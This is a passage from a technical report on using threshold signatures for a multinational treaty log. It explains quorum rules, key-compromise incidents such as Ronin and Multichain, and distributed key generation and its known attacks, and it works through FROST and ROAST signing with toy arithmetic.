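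Lowering the quota to five removes both vetoes, since either rival can be absent if all three neutrals sign. But it weakens protection against two histories, because A and C could sign one history with B and another with D and E. Weights can also let one holder sign alone. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes a company vault with a quota of five, where the owner's code has weight 5 and opens the vault by itself.

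Shamir's method builds weights into a key by giving more shares to holders with more weight. Each rival would get two shares of a 6-of-7 key, and each neutral one. Simmons disliked this because the most senior people had to protect the most secret information, and in some of the applications Simmons had in mind they might have to memorise it. But a computer can store several shares as easily as one.

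The method is less convenient if the weights are awkward numbers, such as each state's percentage of the world's AI chips. *Swiper* (2023) gives holders numbers of shares that only roughly match their weights, then adds a round of voting. Holders vote by announcing that they are willing to sign, and honest holders release their partial signatures only when the votes reach the exact quota. Because the cryptography enforces only an approximate quota, the exact one depends on the holders' honesty.

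Some rules, such as the one requiring two Russians and two Americans, can't be expressed as weights and a quota. A test used in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (Hameed and Slinko, 2013) shows this. If two groups each have two Americans and two Russians, both may act. Swapping a Russian from the first group for an American from the second leaves the first with three Americans and one Russian and the second with one American and three Russians, so neither may act. But the swap doesn't change the total weight of the two groups. If both met the quota before the swap, at least one must still meet it, which contradicts the rule. States that want two officials from each nation therefore have to nest one scheme inside another.

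The UN Security Council veto can be expressed as weighted voting. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones, and Article 27 of the Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" for any decision that isn't procedural. Hameed and Slinko represent this rule with a quota of 39, a weight of 7 for each permanent member and a weight of 1 for each elected member. The permanent members and any four elected members have exactly 39. Without one permanent member, the remaining fourteen members have 28 + 10 = 38, one short of the quota. Seven elected members together can also block a decision. A threshold key with these weights would need 45 shares, any 39 of which could sign.

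Such a key would be stricter than the Council is in practice, because a state that abstained would contribute no partial signature, which has the same effect as refusing. The weights are correct only if no member is absent or abstains, as *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) points out. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*.

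Separate signatures could make abstention possible again. A permanent member could sign a statement that it abstains, and verifiers could accept that in place of its approval, but a member that stayed silent would still stop the log. Verifiers could instead accept any checkpoint unless a permanent member had published an objection to it. The objecting state would then have to get its objection to every verifier, and a hostile log operator might try to block it.

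The Charter's exception for procedural matters may be a more useful model. Any nine members can decide those matters, and nobody has a veto. A treaty could treat ordinary checkpoints as procedural, with a 4-of-5 threshold for signing, and require both rivals to approve a new member or new software. Those approvals would need a separate key, because any four holders who can sign with a 4-of-5 threshold key can also pool their shares, recover the whole key and give it to anyone.

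### Holders that are separate only on paper

These calculations assume that the n key holders are independent. Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, held players' money in a bridge that released funds when five of nine validators signed. Ronin's *Community Alert* acknowledges that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game.

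In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy demand, the DAO let it sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers later got into the company's systems through one employee, took over its four validators and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw funds and couldn't. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers sponsored by North Korea.

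Sky Mavis said afterwards that it would require signatures from eight of the nine validators (Fortune, 2022). A thief would then need eight signatures instead of five, but two validators could block withdrawals, where before it took five. If the company had kept its four validators, it could have frozen the bridge alone. It also planned to add validators, which helps only if other people control them.

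Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, had split its key with multi-party computation, a family of techniques that includes threshold signing. On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took away its chief executive, Zhaojun. The rest of the team contacted the operators of the machines that held the shares and learned that someone had revoked their access. According to the team's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), all the machines ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and no one else on the team could log in.

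About $130 million left the service on 6 and 7 July. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports that the team called this an abnormal transfer by an unknown party, and said Zhaojun's sister moved another $107 million a few days later to keep it safe, before police arrested her too. Blockworks' *Multichain* instead says the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the $130 million. Almost all of this comes from the team, which had an interest in blaming others. But if its description of the cloud account is right, anyone with a single login could undo the splitting of the key, and the arrest of one person locked out every operator.

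A treaty log could end up in the same position without any bad faith. A small neutral state with few specialists might ask the host to run its signing computer, or let an ally sign for it during a busy month. Several states might rent machines from the same cloud company. The treaty should therefore specify who holds each share and who may log in to each signing machine, and it should set an expiry date on any permission to sign for someone else. Inspectors would have to check these arrangements on site, because the checkpoints wouldn't reveal them.

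If the states discover such a weakness, they may want to change the quorum rule. Verifiers would then have to keep the old rule for older checkpoints, just as they keep old lists of members. Gnan and colleagues built a system that can switch rules while it runs. They point out that software using the wrong rule may even accept an old decision that never had enough support, so their system records which rule applied to each decision.

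A log whose holders sign separately could change its quorum by recording each new rule in the log, along with the log size at which it takes effect. This doesn't work with a threshold key if the public key stays the same, because after a change from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5, any three holders who had kept their old shares could still sign. To enforce the new threshold, the states would have to generate a new key and get every verifier to install it.

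## Generating a key that no state ever holds whole

States that choose a threshold signature must create the key shares before they can sign anything, and a flaw at this stage can undo the quorum rule they negotiated.

### The trusted dealer

The simplest method uses one machine, called a trusted dealer. It picks a random private key, splits it with Shamir's method, sends each state one share, publishes the public key and erases everything else. This is very fast, and the states don't have to exchange messages. According to a presentation on Blockchain Commons' website, the published specification of FROST, a well-known threshold signature scheme, relies on such a dealer and doesn't specify how to generate a key without one.

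Ruffing and Nick's *ChillDKG*, a draft standard for creating FROST keys without a dealer, calls the dealer a single point of failure because anyone who compromises it can forge signatures at will. The states could watch the dealer's machine being destroyed afterwards, but that wouldn't show that no copy of the key had left it earlier. The machine's maker could also have rigged its random number generator and worked out the key without a copy. Even if the dealer was honest, every state could blame any conflicting checkpoints that appeared later on a leak from the day the key was created.

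### Each state deals one part

In distributed key generation, each state picks a random number and deals shares of it to the others. The signing key is the sum of these numbers. Most later protocols build on a protocol that the cryptographer Pedersen published in 1991. It runs an earlier method by Feldman once for each state, which lets recipients check their shares.

Suppose three states want a 2-of-3 key, using the same arithmetic modulo 101 as before. Each state picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1, which here is a straight line. State 1 picks 10 + 5x, state 2 picks 12 + 4x and state 3 picks 20 + 8x. Each state evaluates its line at x = 1, 2 and 3, keeps the value at its own number and privately sends each of the other two values to the state with that number. Each state then adds the value it kept to the two it received.

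| | Value for state 1 | Value for state 2 | Value for state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 (10 + 5x) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| From state 2 (12 + 4x) | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| From state 3 (20 + 8x) | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Key share (the sum) | 59 | 76 | 93 |

The three lines add up to 42 + 17x, so these are the same shares the dealer handed out in the earlier example, but this time no machine has computed 42.

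A state could cheat by sending values that don't lie on one line, so before sending them each state publishes commitments to its polynomial. A commitment fixes a number without openly revealing it. The states agree on a public base g, and to commit to a number a state publishes g raised to the power a. For this example g can be 64, with remainders taken on division by 607. (Sixty-four to the power 101 leaves remainder 1, so exponents wrap round at 101, as the shares do.) State 1 commits to its 10 and its 5 by publishing

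64¹⁰ → 288 and 64⁵ → 100.

State 3 can now check the value 25 it received from state 1 by comparing two calculations. From the private value, it computes 64²⁵, which leaves 352. From the public commitments, it computes 288 × 100³, which also leaves 352. The results match because 64¹⁰ × (64⁵)³ is 64 to the power 10 + 5 × 3, or 25. If state 1 had sent 26, the first calculation would have given 69.

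In general, suppose a state's polynomial has coefficients a₀, a₁, …, a₍t−1₎ and its commitments are A₀ = g^a₀, A₁ = g^a₁ and so on. State j accepts the private value s if

g^s = A₀ × A₁^j × A₂^(j²) × … × A₍t−1₎^(j^(t−1)).

This is the Feldman check. The public key is the product of every state's first commitment. In this example, the commitments are 288, 247 and 392, and their product after modular reduction is 339, which equals 64⁴² under the same modulus. Anyone can compute the public key from the published commitments, including countries that have no share.

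With numbers this small, anyone could recover the exponent 10 from 288 by trying all 101 possibilities. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could find it, which is a reason to consider other signature schemes. The setup involves little data. Five states creating a 4-of-5 key would each publish four commitments and send four private values, for a total of 20 of each.

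### Complaints and dropouts

If a value fails the check, the state that received it publishes a complaint. The sender must respond by publishing the value, and everyone checks it. If the value passes, the complaining state uses it. If it fails, or the sender doesn't respond, the others disqualify the sender and leave its polynomial out of every sum.

A false complaint achieves little. If state 3 pretends that the 25 was wrong, state 1 publishes the 25, everyone sees that it fits, and state 3 has only exposed a component of its own share. Its allies learn only what it could have told them anyway. The procedure also never has to establish what state 1 sent in private, which would be one state's word against another's.

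If a state drops out after sending valid values to everyone, the others can finish with its polynomial included. If it drops out earlier, they have to stop or continue without it. Ruffing and Nick argue against continuing, because removing one participant turns a t-of-n key into a (t−1)-of-(n−1) key, so three states could sign where the treaty required four. Whoever decides that a participant is unresponsive also gains the power to exclude it. In Ruffing and Nick's protocol, the session therefore fails if even one participant is absent, and the participants investigate and try again.

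This gives every state a veto over the log's creation. Ruffing and Nick reply that participants rarely create keys, whereas a working system must be able to keep signing. Their reply seems reasonable for a treaty log too, since a state that blocks key generation stops a log that isn't running yet, while a later refusal to sign interrupts one that others already rely on. But a government could stall for a year by claiming technical problems. The treaty should specify how many attempts must fail before the other states may start again without it, and what quorum rule they would then use.

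### A late participant who takes the whole key

In the worst attack on key generation, a state only has to wait until the others have published their first commitments. Suppose states 1 and 2 have published 288 and 247, and state 3 hasn't published yet. State 3 picks the joint private key it wants, say 50. The matching public key is 64⁵⁰, which leaves a remainder of 76. State 3 then publishes 369 as its first commitment, because 288 × 247 × 369 also leaves 76. Everyone multiplies the commitments and accepts 76 as the joint public key, but only state 3 knows the private key.

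In a group of realistic size, state 3 wouldn't know the exponent behind 369, so it couldn't deal shares of it honestly. *Weaknesses in Some Threshold Cryptosystems* (Langford, 1996) describes how it could still cheat. State 3 can choose t − 1 private values at random and then calculate further commitments that fit them, so t − 1 honest states will find that their values pass the Feldman check. It has no valid values for the other states, so they must all be conspirators who don't report the failed check. The attack therefore takes n − t + 1 conspirators, including state 3.

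Stealing an unprotected key takes as many states as blocking a signature does, so a stricter quorum rule makes the attack easier. Under 3-of-5 it takes three states, which could already sign anything without it. Under 4-of-5 it takes two, so a pair of allies that should at most be able to halt the log could forge any checkpoint. If all five had to sign, one state could carry out the attack alone.

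The thief could also hide the theft during normal signing. Langford describes a member of an n-of-n group who knows the group's key but no longer knows her own share of it. She produces the whole signature, subtracts the other members' partial signatures and presents the remainder as her contribution.

Langford gives the two standard fixes. The states can publish hashes of their commitments and reveal the commitments only when all the hashes are in, so that no state can choose its commitment in response to the others'. Or each state can sign its own name using its secret number as the private key, producing a signature now called a proof of possession. State 3 couldn't do this, because it doesn't know the exponent behind 369.

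Langford's attacks helped dissuade the designers of the 1999 monitoring network from using threshold cryptography, but Langford wrote that a commitment phase would "quite easily" make the signature schemes resistant to this attack. However, implementers can easily leave that phase out.

*REACTIVE*, a 2024 paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, found that this had happened in elections. Verifiable voting systems often split the key that decrypts the votes among several trustees, who create it by the same methods. A 2013 paper by Cortier and colleagues, one of the few references that define a full threshold protocol for elections, included a proof of security for any threshold. Cortier and colleagues overlooked that Pedersen's checks protect the key only if at least t honest trustees perform them. *REACTIVE* shows the consequence with three trustees, all of whom must take part in decryption.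 One is honest, and another waits and picks its commitment as state 3 did above. The honest trustee's check passes, and the session's record looks the same as that of an honest session.

Belenios, a voting system that cites the 2013 paper, avoided the problem by luck. Its designers had added a step in which each trustee proves that it knows its final key share, and Benaloh and colleagues give a new proof that this step is enough. Reviewers for a treaty log should therefore check that a protocol's proof covers the threshold the states have chosen, and that the software follows the protocol in the proof.

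### Nudging the key

Proofs of possession stop a state from choosing the key, but the state may still be able to influence it. In Pedersen's protocol, the commitments are public before the complaints are settled, so state 3 can see that the public key would be 339 with its contribution and 117 without it. Suppose it wants a key below 300, as about half of all possible keys are. It sends another participant a bad value, ignores the complaint and lets the others disqualify it. With two candidates to choose from, it can get a key below 300 about three times in four.

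*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) analyses this bias and presents a protocol without it. The states first use a different kind of commitment, which reveals nothing about the public key, and they settle all complaints before publishing the ordinary commitments. If a state then refuses to publish its ordinary commitments, the others pool the values it sent them and reconstruct its number, so withdrawing no longer changes the key. The protocol takes more computation and messages, and works only if enough honest states remain to do the reconstruction.

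For a treaty log, the bias probably doesn't matter much. Gennaro and colleagues also prove that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, which FROST produces, because a slightly biased choice of key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* extends this result to several other schemes. States that wanted to remove the bias anyway would need at least two rounds of messages, because Katz proves in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that no one-round protocol can avoid it, whatever the parties set up beforehand.

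### Raising the threshold in secret

A state can sabotage the log by picking a polynomial whose degree is too high. Suppose state 3 picks the curve 20 + 8x + x² instead of the line 20 + 8x and publishes three commitments instead of two. Every private value passes the Feldman check, because the values do lie on the curve. The public key is still 339, since the constant terms haven't changed. But the final shares are now 60, 80 and 1, and when states 1 and 3 combine theirs with the weights for a line, they get 39 instead of 42, so their signatures fail. The key has become 3-of-3, and with a polynomial of even higher degree, nobody could have used it at all.

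The security company Trail of Bits noticed this while reviewing a client's code, which happened to be protected, and then checked other implementations. Its *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) lists ten vulnerable ones, including the reference implementation of FROST, and warns that some software might blame honest participants when signing fails. The fix is to count each participant's commitments and abort if there aren't exactly t.

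The states can also test the key before they adopt it. Every group of the minimum size needed to sign should produce a trial signature, which means five groups for a 4-of-5 key and 21 for a 5-of-7 key. A single trial with all five states would still succeed if someone had raised the threshold from four to five.

### When the states disagree about whether it worked

A complaint works only if every state receives it. Suppose state 3 sends a bad value to state 1 and a good one to state 2, and state 1's complaint never reaches state 2. State 2 thinks the session has succeeded and announces the public key, which verifiers then install. State 1 has no usable share, so the log can't sign without state 3. This gives state 3 a veto, which the 2-of-3 rule was supposed to prevent. Ruffing and Nick describe an equivalent failure for a shared Bitcoin wallet, where the honest participant sends money to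 the new key and loses the money.

Academic protocols avoid this by assuming a reliable broadcast channel, on which nobody can tell different things to different people. In their 2025 talk *No More Guesswork*, Nick and Ruffing complained that no obvious off-the-shelf version exists and that even careful programmers who follow the papers can end up with a broken system. They counted many implementations of FROST signing but very few deployments, so states that adopted it would have little operational experience to draw on.

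ChillDKG combines Pedersen's distributed key generation protocol with proofs of possession, and each participant has a long-term identity key that the others have verified in advance. A coordinator passes the messages along, with the private values encrypted. It can make the session fail but can't learn the key or forge signatures. At the end, every participant signs the session transcript with its identity key, and a participant accepts the new key only when it has valid signatures from all n participants. This list of signatures is called a success certificate. A participant that has one can later show it to any honest participant that got stuck, to convince it that the session succeeded.

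The transcript also serves as a backup because it contains the encrypted private values. A state whose signing machine breaks can rebuild its share from its identity key and a copy of the transcript, which any other participant can provide. A state should therefore never erase its identity key just because a session seems to have failed, since another state may have a certificate. For the same reason, nobody should rely on the public key until all states have confirmed that they accept it.

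ChillDKG is less helpful for assigning blame. A participant that aborts can usually name a culprit, but honest participants may name different ones, and in general nobody else can verify the accusation. A dishonest coordinator can make one honest participant blame another. This is a more serious problem between rival states than between companies, because a false accusation of sabotage could end the talks. The log operator is the obvious candidate for coordinator, but it would be wiser to give the job to someone with less at stake, or to have the states also exchange signed messages directly.

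The specification is also still young. In *BIP Draft*, Ruffing (2024) announced an update to the draft that fixed a security flaw in which the certificate's signatures didn't cover the whole message.

### Deadlines and the number of honest states

Deadlines cause a further problem, because a state that doesn't answer a complaint in time may be refusing or may just have a bad connection. Until recently, key generation protocols assumed that messages arrive within a known time. In *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation*, Das, Yurek and colleagues point out that these protocols are vulnerable when messages take longer. Their own protocol is asynchronous, which means it stays secure and eventually finishes however slow the network is, provided that fewer than a third of the participants are malicious.

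They tested it on Amazon servers around the world. With 32 participants it took 3 seconds and each sent 0.7 megabytes. With 64 it took 9.5 seconds and each sent 2.9 megabytes. That protocol lets a third of the participants use the key, which is too few for a treaty log. A later version by Das, Xiang and colleagues, in *Practical Asynchronous High-threshold Distributed Key Generation and Distributed Polynomial Sampling*, allows higher thresholds. In tests with up to 128 participants, it cut running time by 90% and bandwidth by 80% compared with the best earlier method. Five or seven states would have no trouble with the computation.

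The protocols differ more in what they assume about the participants.

| Protocol | Quorum rules it can protect | Can one state prevent it from finishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen, without proofs of possession | n at least 2t − 1, so up to 3-of-5 or 4-of-7 | No, the others can disqualify it |
| Gennaro and colleagues | The same, and without bias | No |
| ChillDKG | Any, as long as fewer than t participants are dishonest | Yes |
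| High-threshold asynchronous | Up to 4-of-5 or 5-of-7, if fewer than a third are dishonest | No |

Rules such as 4-of-5 and 5-of-7 best protect a log against two histories, but the first two protocols do not cover them, so the choice is between the asynchronous protocol and ChillDKG. With five states, the asynchronous protocol is safe only if at most one cheats during key generation. ChillDKG keeps the key safe even if three cheat, but any one state can stop the session. ChillDKG seems better suited to rival states, because they can repeat a failed session but may never find out that a key was stolen.

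### The transcript and its limits

Each state should keep a full transcript of the key generation, including the participants' identity keys, the threshold, every commitment and proof of possession, every complaint and answer, the encrypted private values, the resulting public key, and every participant's signature on all of this. With the transcript, any state can recalculate the public key years later and show that verifiers are using the key the states created.

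The participants also need to be sure that they all have the same transcript, and election software offers some models. The developers of Verificatum suggest that operators meet in person with their laptops and compare hashes. Belenios uses a less thorough check, in which each trustee confirms that its own key appears in the published list. Benaloh and colleagues advise trustees to agree on all the keys. ElectionGuard publishes a record of the session, and each trustee compares its hash with one computed from its own data. Meeting in person is the most demanding method, but it has an advantage for rivals, because if a server distributes the identity keys instead, a dishonest participant can later claim that the key listed under its name was never its own.

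An outside country can learn less from the transcript than a participant can, because five states that had secretly created one whole key could stage the protocol and produce a flawless transcript. A participant at least knows that it drew its own number at random and gave each of the others only the one value the protocol requires.

Even that knowledge depends on the participant's software. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees usually run programs from a single source and press the buttons they are told to press. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens created a threshold key on devices with preinstalled software. The election administrator then kept the devices in a safe, along with thumb drives that held copies of the keys. If four of five states ran a program from the same supplier, a back door in it could give that supplier four shares and therefore the whole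 key.

Each state should therefore write its own program from a common specification, or at least review the code well ahead of time. Benaloh and colleagues estimate that the simplest method, which needs every participant's number and has nobody deal shares, takes a dozen lines of Python that an expert can read during the ceremony. But they doubt that even an expert would be comfortable reviewing a full threshold protocol that way.

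A small group could regain some of that simplicity by copying numbers instead of dealing shares. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees around a table who each give a copy of their secret to the person on their left, after which any two have all three secrets. For a 4-of-5 key, each pair of states could hold one random number in common, and the key would be the sum of all ten numbers. Any four states would have all ten, while any three would lack the number held by the other two. The states would still need proofs of possession, and the method scales poorly, since a 5-of-7 key would take 35 numbers.

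## Signing a checkpoint with key shares

The states need to sign each checkpoint without bringing their key shares together. FROST, which Komlo and Goldberg published in 2020, lets them do this in two rounds of messages. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), known as RFC 9591, gives the full specification. RFC 9591 has the backing of an internet research group on cryptography but isn't an official standard.

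FROST produces a type of signature named after the cryptographer Schnorr. A single signer with private key s and public key Y = g^s makes one by picking a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computing R = g^r. The signer then hashes R, Y and the message m together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes

z = r + c × s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). A verifier recomputes c and checks that

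g^z = R × Y^c,

which holds because g^(r + cs) equals g^r × (g^s)^c.

Without the nonce, z would be c × s, and anyone could divide by c to find the key s. The hash prevents forgery. Without it, someone who lacked the key could pick z and c and then solve the equation for R. Because c must be the hash of R, a forger would need to know R before choosing c.

Schnorr signing is easy to split among several holders because the formula for z contains only a sum and a multiplication by a public number. If each holder has a part of r and a part of s, each can compute a part of z, and the parts add up to the z of a valid signature.

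### The two rounds of FROST

A coordinator chooses which holders will sign, relays their messages and then acts as the combiner. It learns no secrets. Even a dishonest coordinator working with t − 1 holders can't forge a signature, although it can block signing.

In the first round, each holder i picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ. Anyone who guessed a holder's nonces could compute its key share from its partial signature, so the holder makes each nonce by hashing 32 random bytes with its key share. That keeps the nonces unpredictable to outsiders even if the random number generator is poor, but a generator that repeated its output would still repeat nonces. The holders can do this round in advance because it doesn't require the message.

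In the second round, the coordinator sends each chosen holder the message m and a list B of the number and two commitments of every holder in the group. Each holder checks that its own commitments are on the list and that it is willing to sign this checkpoint, then computes the following values.

| Value | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Binding factor, one for each member | ρᵢ = H₁(Y, m, B, i) | Ties each holder's nonces to this message and this group, which stops a forgery described below |
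| Joint commitment | R = the product of Dⱼ × Eⱼ^ρⱼ over all members j | Combines everyone's nonces, so that no holder knows the joint nonce |
| Challenge | c = H₂(R, Y, m) | Prevents anyone from choosing R last or moving the signature to another message or key |
| Lagrange weight | λᵢ = the product of j/(j − i) over all other members j | Lets the shares of any t holders stand in for the private key |
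| Partial signature | zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ | Uses the key share sᵢ while the nonces hide it |

H₁ and H₂ are separate hash functions. Each holder sends its partial signature zᵢ to the coordinator and erases its nonces. The coordinator adds these to get z, checks the result and publishes (R, z). Verifiers use the same equation as for a single signer.

With Ed25519, a widely used elliptic curve signature system, each commitment and each partial signature is 32 bytes. For each checkpoint, a holder sends two commitments and one partial signature, or 96 bytes in total. The finished signature is 64 bytes.

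### A signature from shares 59 and 93

Holders 1 and 3 of the 2-of-3 key from the earlier examples can now sign. Their shares are 59 and 93, and their weights modulo 101 are 52 and 50. As before, this toy version replaces the elliptic curve with remainders on division by 607. It also omits the binding step and uses 10 and 20 as the holders' effective nonces (dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ). Suppose the hash gives a challenge of 7.

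Holder 1 computes 10 + 7 × 52 × 59 = 21,486, which leaves 74 modulo 101.

Holder 3 computes 20 + 7 × 50 × 93 = 32,570, which leaves 48.

The sum is 122, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 101. A single signer holding the whole key of 42 and using a nonce of 30 would have computed 30 + 7 × 42 = 324, which also leaves 21. The two holders have produced the same signature without either of them or the coordinator computing the whole key.

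Anyone can verify the signature using the joint commitment, 64³⁰, which equals 601 modulo 607, and the public key, 339. The left side of the equation, 64²¹, and the right side, 601 × 339⁷, both equal 201 modulo 607.

### A forgery from many open sessions

The first draft of FROST, from January 2020, was safe if the holders finished one signing session before starting the next, but not if they had many open at once. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019) had already reported serious problems in similar schemes where every member has to sign. *On the (in)security of ROS*, by Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, later presented a much faster attack.

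Suppose three states want to forge a checkpoint under a 4-of-5 rule and India is the honest fourth signer. Without binding factors, India's partial signature in each session is its nonce plus the challenge times a fixed secret number, the product of India's share and its weight. The three states proceed as follows.

1. They open 256 sessions with India and collect its commitment in each one, without finishing any.
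2. In each session they prepare two possible nonces of their own. Each leads to a different joint commitment and so to a different challenge, which lets them choose between two challenges, a and b, to put to India.
3. They number the sessions from 0 to 255 and give session k a multiplier of 2^k/(b − a). They raise India's commitment in each session to the power of its multiplier and multiply the results together. This product becomes R for the forged checkpoint, and hashing it gives the challenge they need.
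4. They choose a or b in each session so that the challenges, times their multipliers, add up to the challenge they need. Switching session k from a to b raises the total by exactly 2^k, so the sessions are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To raise the total by 75, for instance, they switch the sessions worth 64, 8, 2 and 1.
5. India answers all 256 sessions. The conspirators add up its answers with the same multipliers and get a valid partial signature from India on the forged checkpoint. They add their own contributions to complete it.

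India's own checks wouldn't help, because every checkpoint it agreed to sign could be genuine. A log operator working with the conspirators could add 256 harmless entries and ask for a checkpoint after each one.

Benhamouda and colleagues implemented the attack on a closely related scheme that uses 256-bit curves, and it took a few seconds with 256 open sessions. It would take about 2³² steps with 128 sessions, which is still easy for an ordinary computer, and about 2⁵⁵ steps with 16 sessions.

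Komlo and Goldberg corrected the flaw on 19 July 2020 by adding the second nonce and the binding factors. If the conspirators now change their own nonces in step 2, the list B changes, which changes India's binding factor and therefore its effective commitment, D × E^ρ. The conspirators must fix the product in step 3 before choosing between a and b, but each choice now gives them a different commitment from India, so the final sum no longer fits.

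A variant called FROST2 saves some computation, but Connolly and colleagues recommend against it because it no longer guarantees that the group that started a session is the one that finished it. Research on strengthening the variant continues, for example in *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026). Five states would save so little computation with FROST2 that they might as well use the original.

### Missing and bad partial signatures

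FROST needs an answer from every holder on the list B. If the coordinator picks four of five states and one stops responding, the fifth can't take its place, because the joint commitment already includes the missing state's nonces and the weights depend on who is in the group. The holders have to start again with a new group and new nonces. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (2026) notes that most threshold Schnorr schemes based on Shamir's method tie the nonce to a particular set of signers.

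A holder can also send a wrong value. The coordinator finds this out when the finished signature fails verification, and can then test each partial signature separately. It needs each holder's public share value, Yᵢ = g^sᵢ, which anyone can calculate from the commitments in the key generation transcript. A partial signature is correct if

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ × Yᵢ^(c × λᵢ).

In the toy example, holder 3's effective commitment is 64²⁰, which leaves 392, and its public share value is 64⁹³, which leaves 284. The exponent on the right is 7 × 50 = 350, or 47 modulo 101, so the right side is 392 × 284⁴⁷, which leaves 182. The correct partial signature, 48, makes the left side 64⁴⁸, which also leaves 182. If holder 3 had sent 49, the left side would have been 115, and the coordinator would know holder 3's value was wrong.

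The test shows which value is wrong, but the coordinator also needs to know who sent it, so Connolly and colleagues assume authenticated channels when they discuss tracing. Rival states would need more, because the coordinator might have to convince other governments of who sent the value. Each holder should sign its messages with its long-term identity key, so that anyone can repeat the test.

A dishonest coordinator could still frame an honest holder by sending it a different list from everyone else's. The holder would calculate correctly from the wrong list, and its answer would fail the test. To protect itself, each holder should sign its answer together with a hash of the list and the message it received.

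As in key generation, when a state sends nothing, nobody can tell whether it has refused or its message is late. FROST leaves the application to detect missing messages and decide how to respond. Deliberate refusal is a political problem, which a later section covers.

### How ROAST gets to a signature

The coordinator may wait forever for a silent holder, but setting a deadline may exclude an honest holder with a slow connection. It could instead open a session for every possible group at once. This would be manageable for a 4-of-5 rule, which has five groups, but a 7-of-13 rule has 1,716.

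*ROAST* describes a simple way of running FROST that avoids both problems. The method was designed with the operators of Liquid in mind, a network connected to Bitcoin where software has to collect signatures from 11 of 15 operators automatically. A treaty log that issued checkpoints every hour would need similar software.

The coordinator keeps a list of ready holders, those who have sent fresh commitments and have no unanswered request. Whenever t holders are ready, the coordinator takes them off the list and starts a session with them. When a holder returns a correct partial signature, it attaches new commitments and goes back on the list. The coordinator never cancels a session, so a slow answer can still complete it.

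Suppose the United States, China, India and Brazil start a session under a 4-of-5 rule, and Brazil doesn't answer. The other three each answer and include new commitments. Japan, the fifth holder, is also ready, so the coordinator starts a second session with Japan and the three that answered, and this session produces a signature. If Brazil answers an hour later, the first session also finishes. The log then has two valid signatures on the same checkpoint, which is harmless because both cover the same size and root hash.

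A holder can't delay more than one session, since it gets no new request until it has answered the last one. If at least t holders are honest, the rest can delay at most n − t sessions, so the coordinator needs at most n − t + 1. That is two sessions for 4-of-5, three for 5-of-7 and seven for 7-of-13. ROAST can't produce a signature if fewer than t holders are willing to sign.

The paper *ROAST* (2022) lists what a signing scheme must have for this to work: one preparatory round and one signing round, a way to identify bad answers, and security when many sessions are open at once. The early draft of FROST would have failed the last requirement.

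The coordinator can still block signing by not doing its job. Ruffing's talk *ROAST* suggests running n − t + 1 copies of the protocol, each with a different holder as coordinator. At most n − t holders are dishonest, so at least one copy has an honest coordinator. Under 4-of-5 this means two copies and twice as many messages, which is worth it to avoid depending on the host state.

Ruffing and colleagues also report tests of an unoptimised prototype, with the coordinator in San Francisco and all the signers on one server in Frankfurt. A round trip between them took 153 milliseconds. With an 11-of-15 rule, the prototype produced a signature in under a second when the missing signers crashed at random, and in about a second when they worked together to disrupt it. Even a 67-of-100 group with 33 disruptive members took only a few seconds, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures*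 (2023) gives a figure of three seconds for that size. Such delays would hardly matter for a log with five or seven holders and hourly checkpoints. For a master's thesis, Schacher (2024) added ROAST to Thetacrypt, a software library that previously had no robust threshold signature scheme.

### Why a restored backup can reveal a share

A holder must never use a nonce twice. In the toy example, holder 3 used the nonce 20 to answer the challenge 7 and sent 48. Suppose its machine then breaks down, and technicians restore a backup from before it answered. The nonce is still in the backup. The coordinator asks for a signature on another checkpoint, with a challenge of 9, and the machine answers

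20 + 9 × 50 × 93 = 41,870,

which leaves 56 modulo 101. Anyone who has both answers can subtract them, and the nonce disappears. The difference, 8, is the share times the weight, 50, times the difference between the challenges, 2. So 8 is 100 times the share. Modulo 101, multiplying by 100 is the same as multiplying by −1, so the share is −8, which is 93.

In full FROST the binding factor also changes with each message, so the thief has to find two nonces as well as the share. That takes three answers made with the same pair of nonces, which give three equations for the three unknowns. But the specification forbids even one reuse, and states shouldn't rely on a restored machine reusing its nonces only once, because a dishonest coordinator that noticed the repeated commitments could keep sending new requests.

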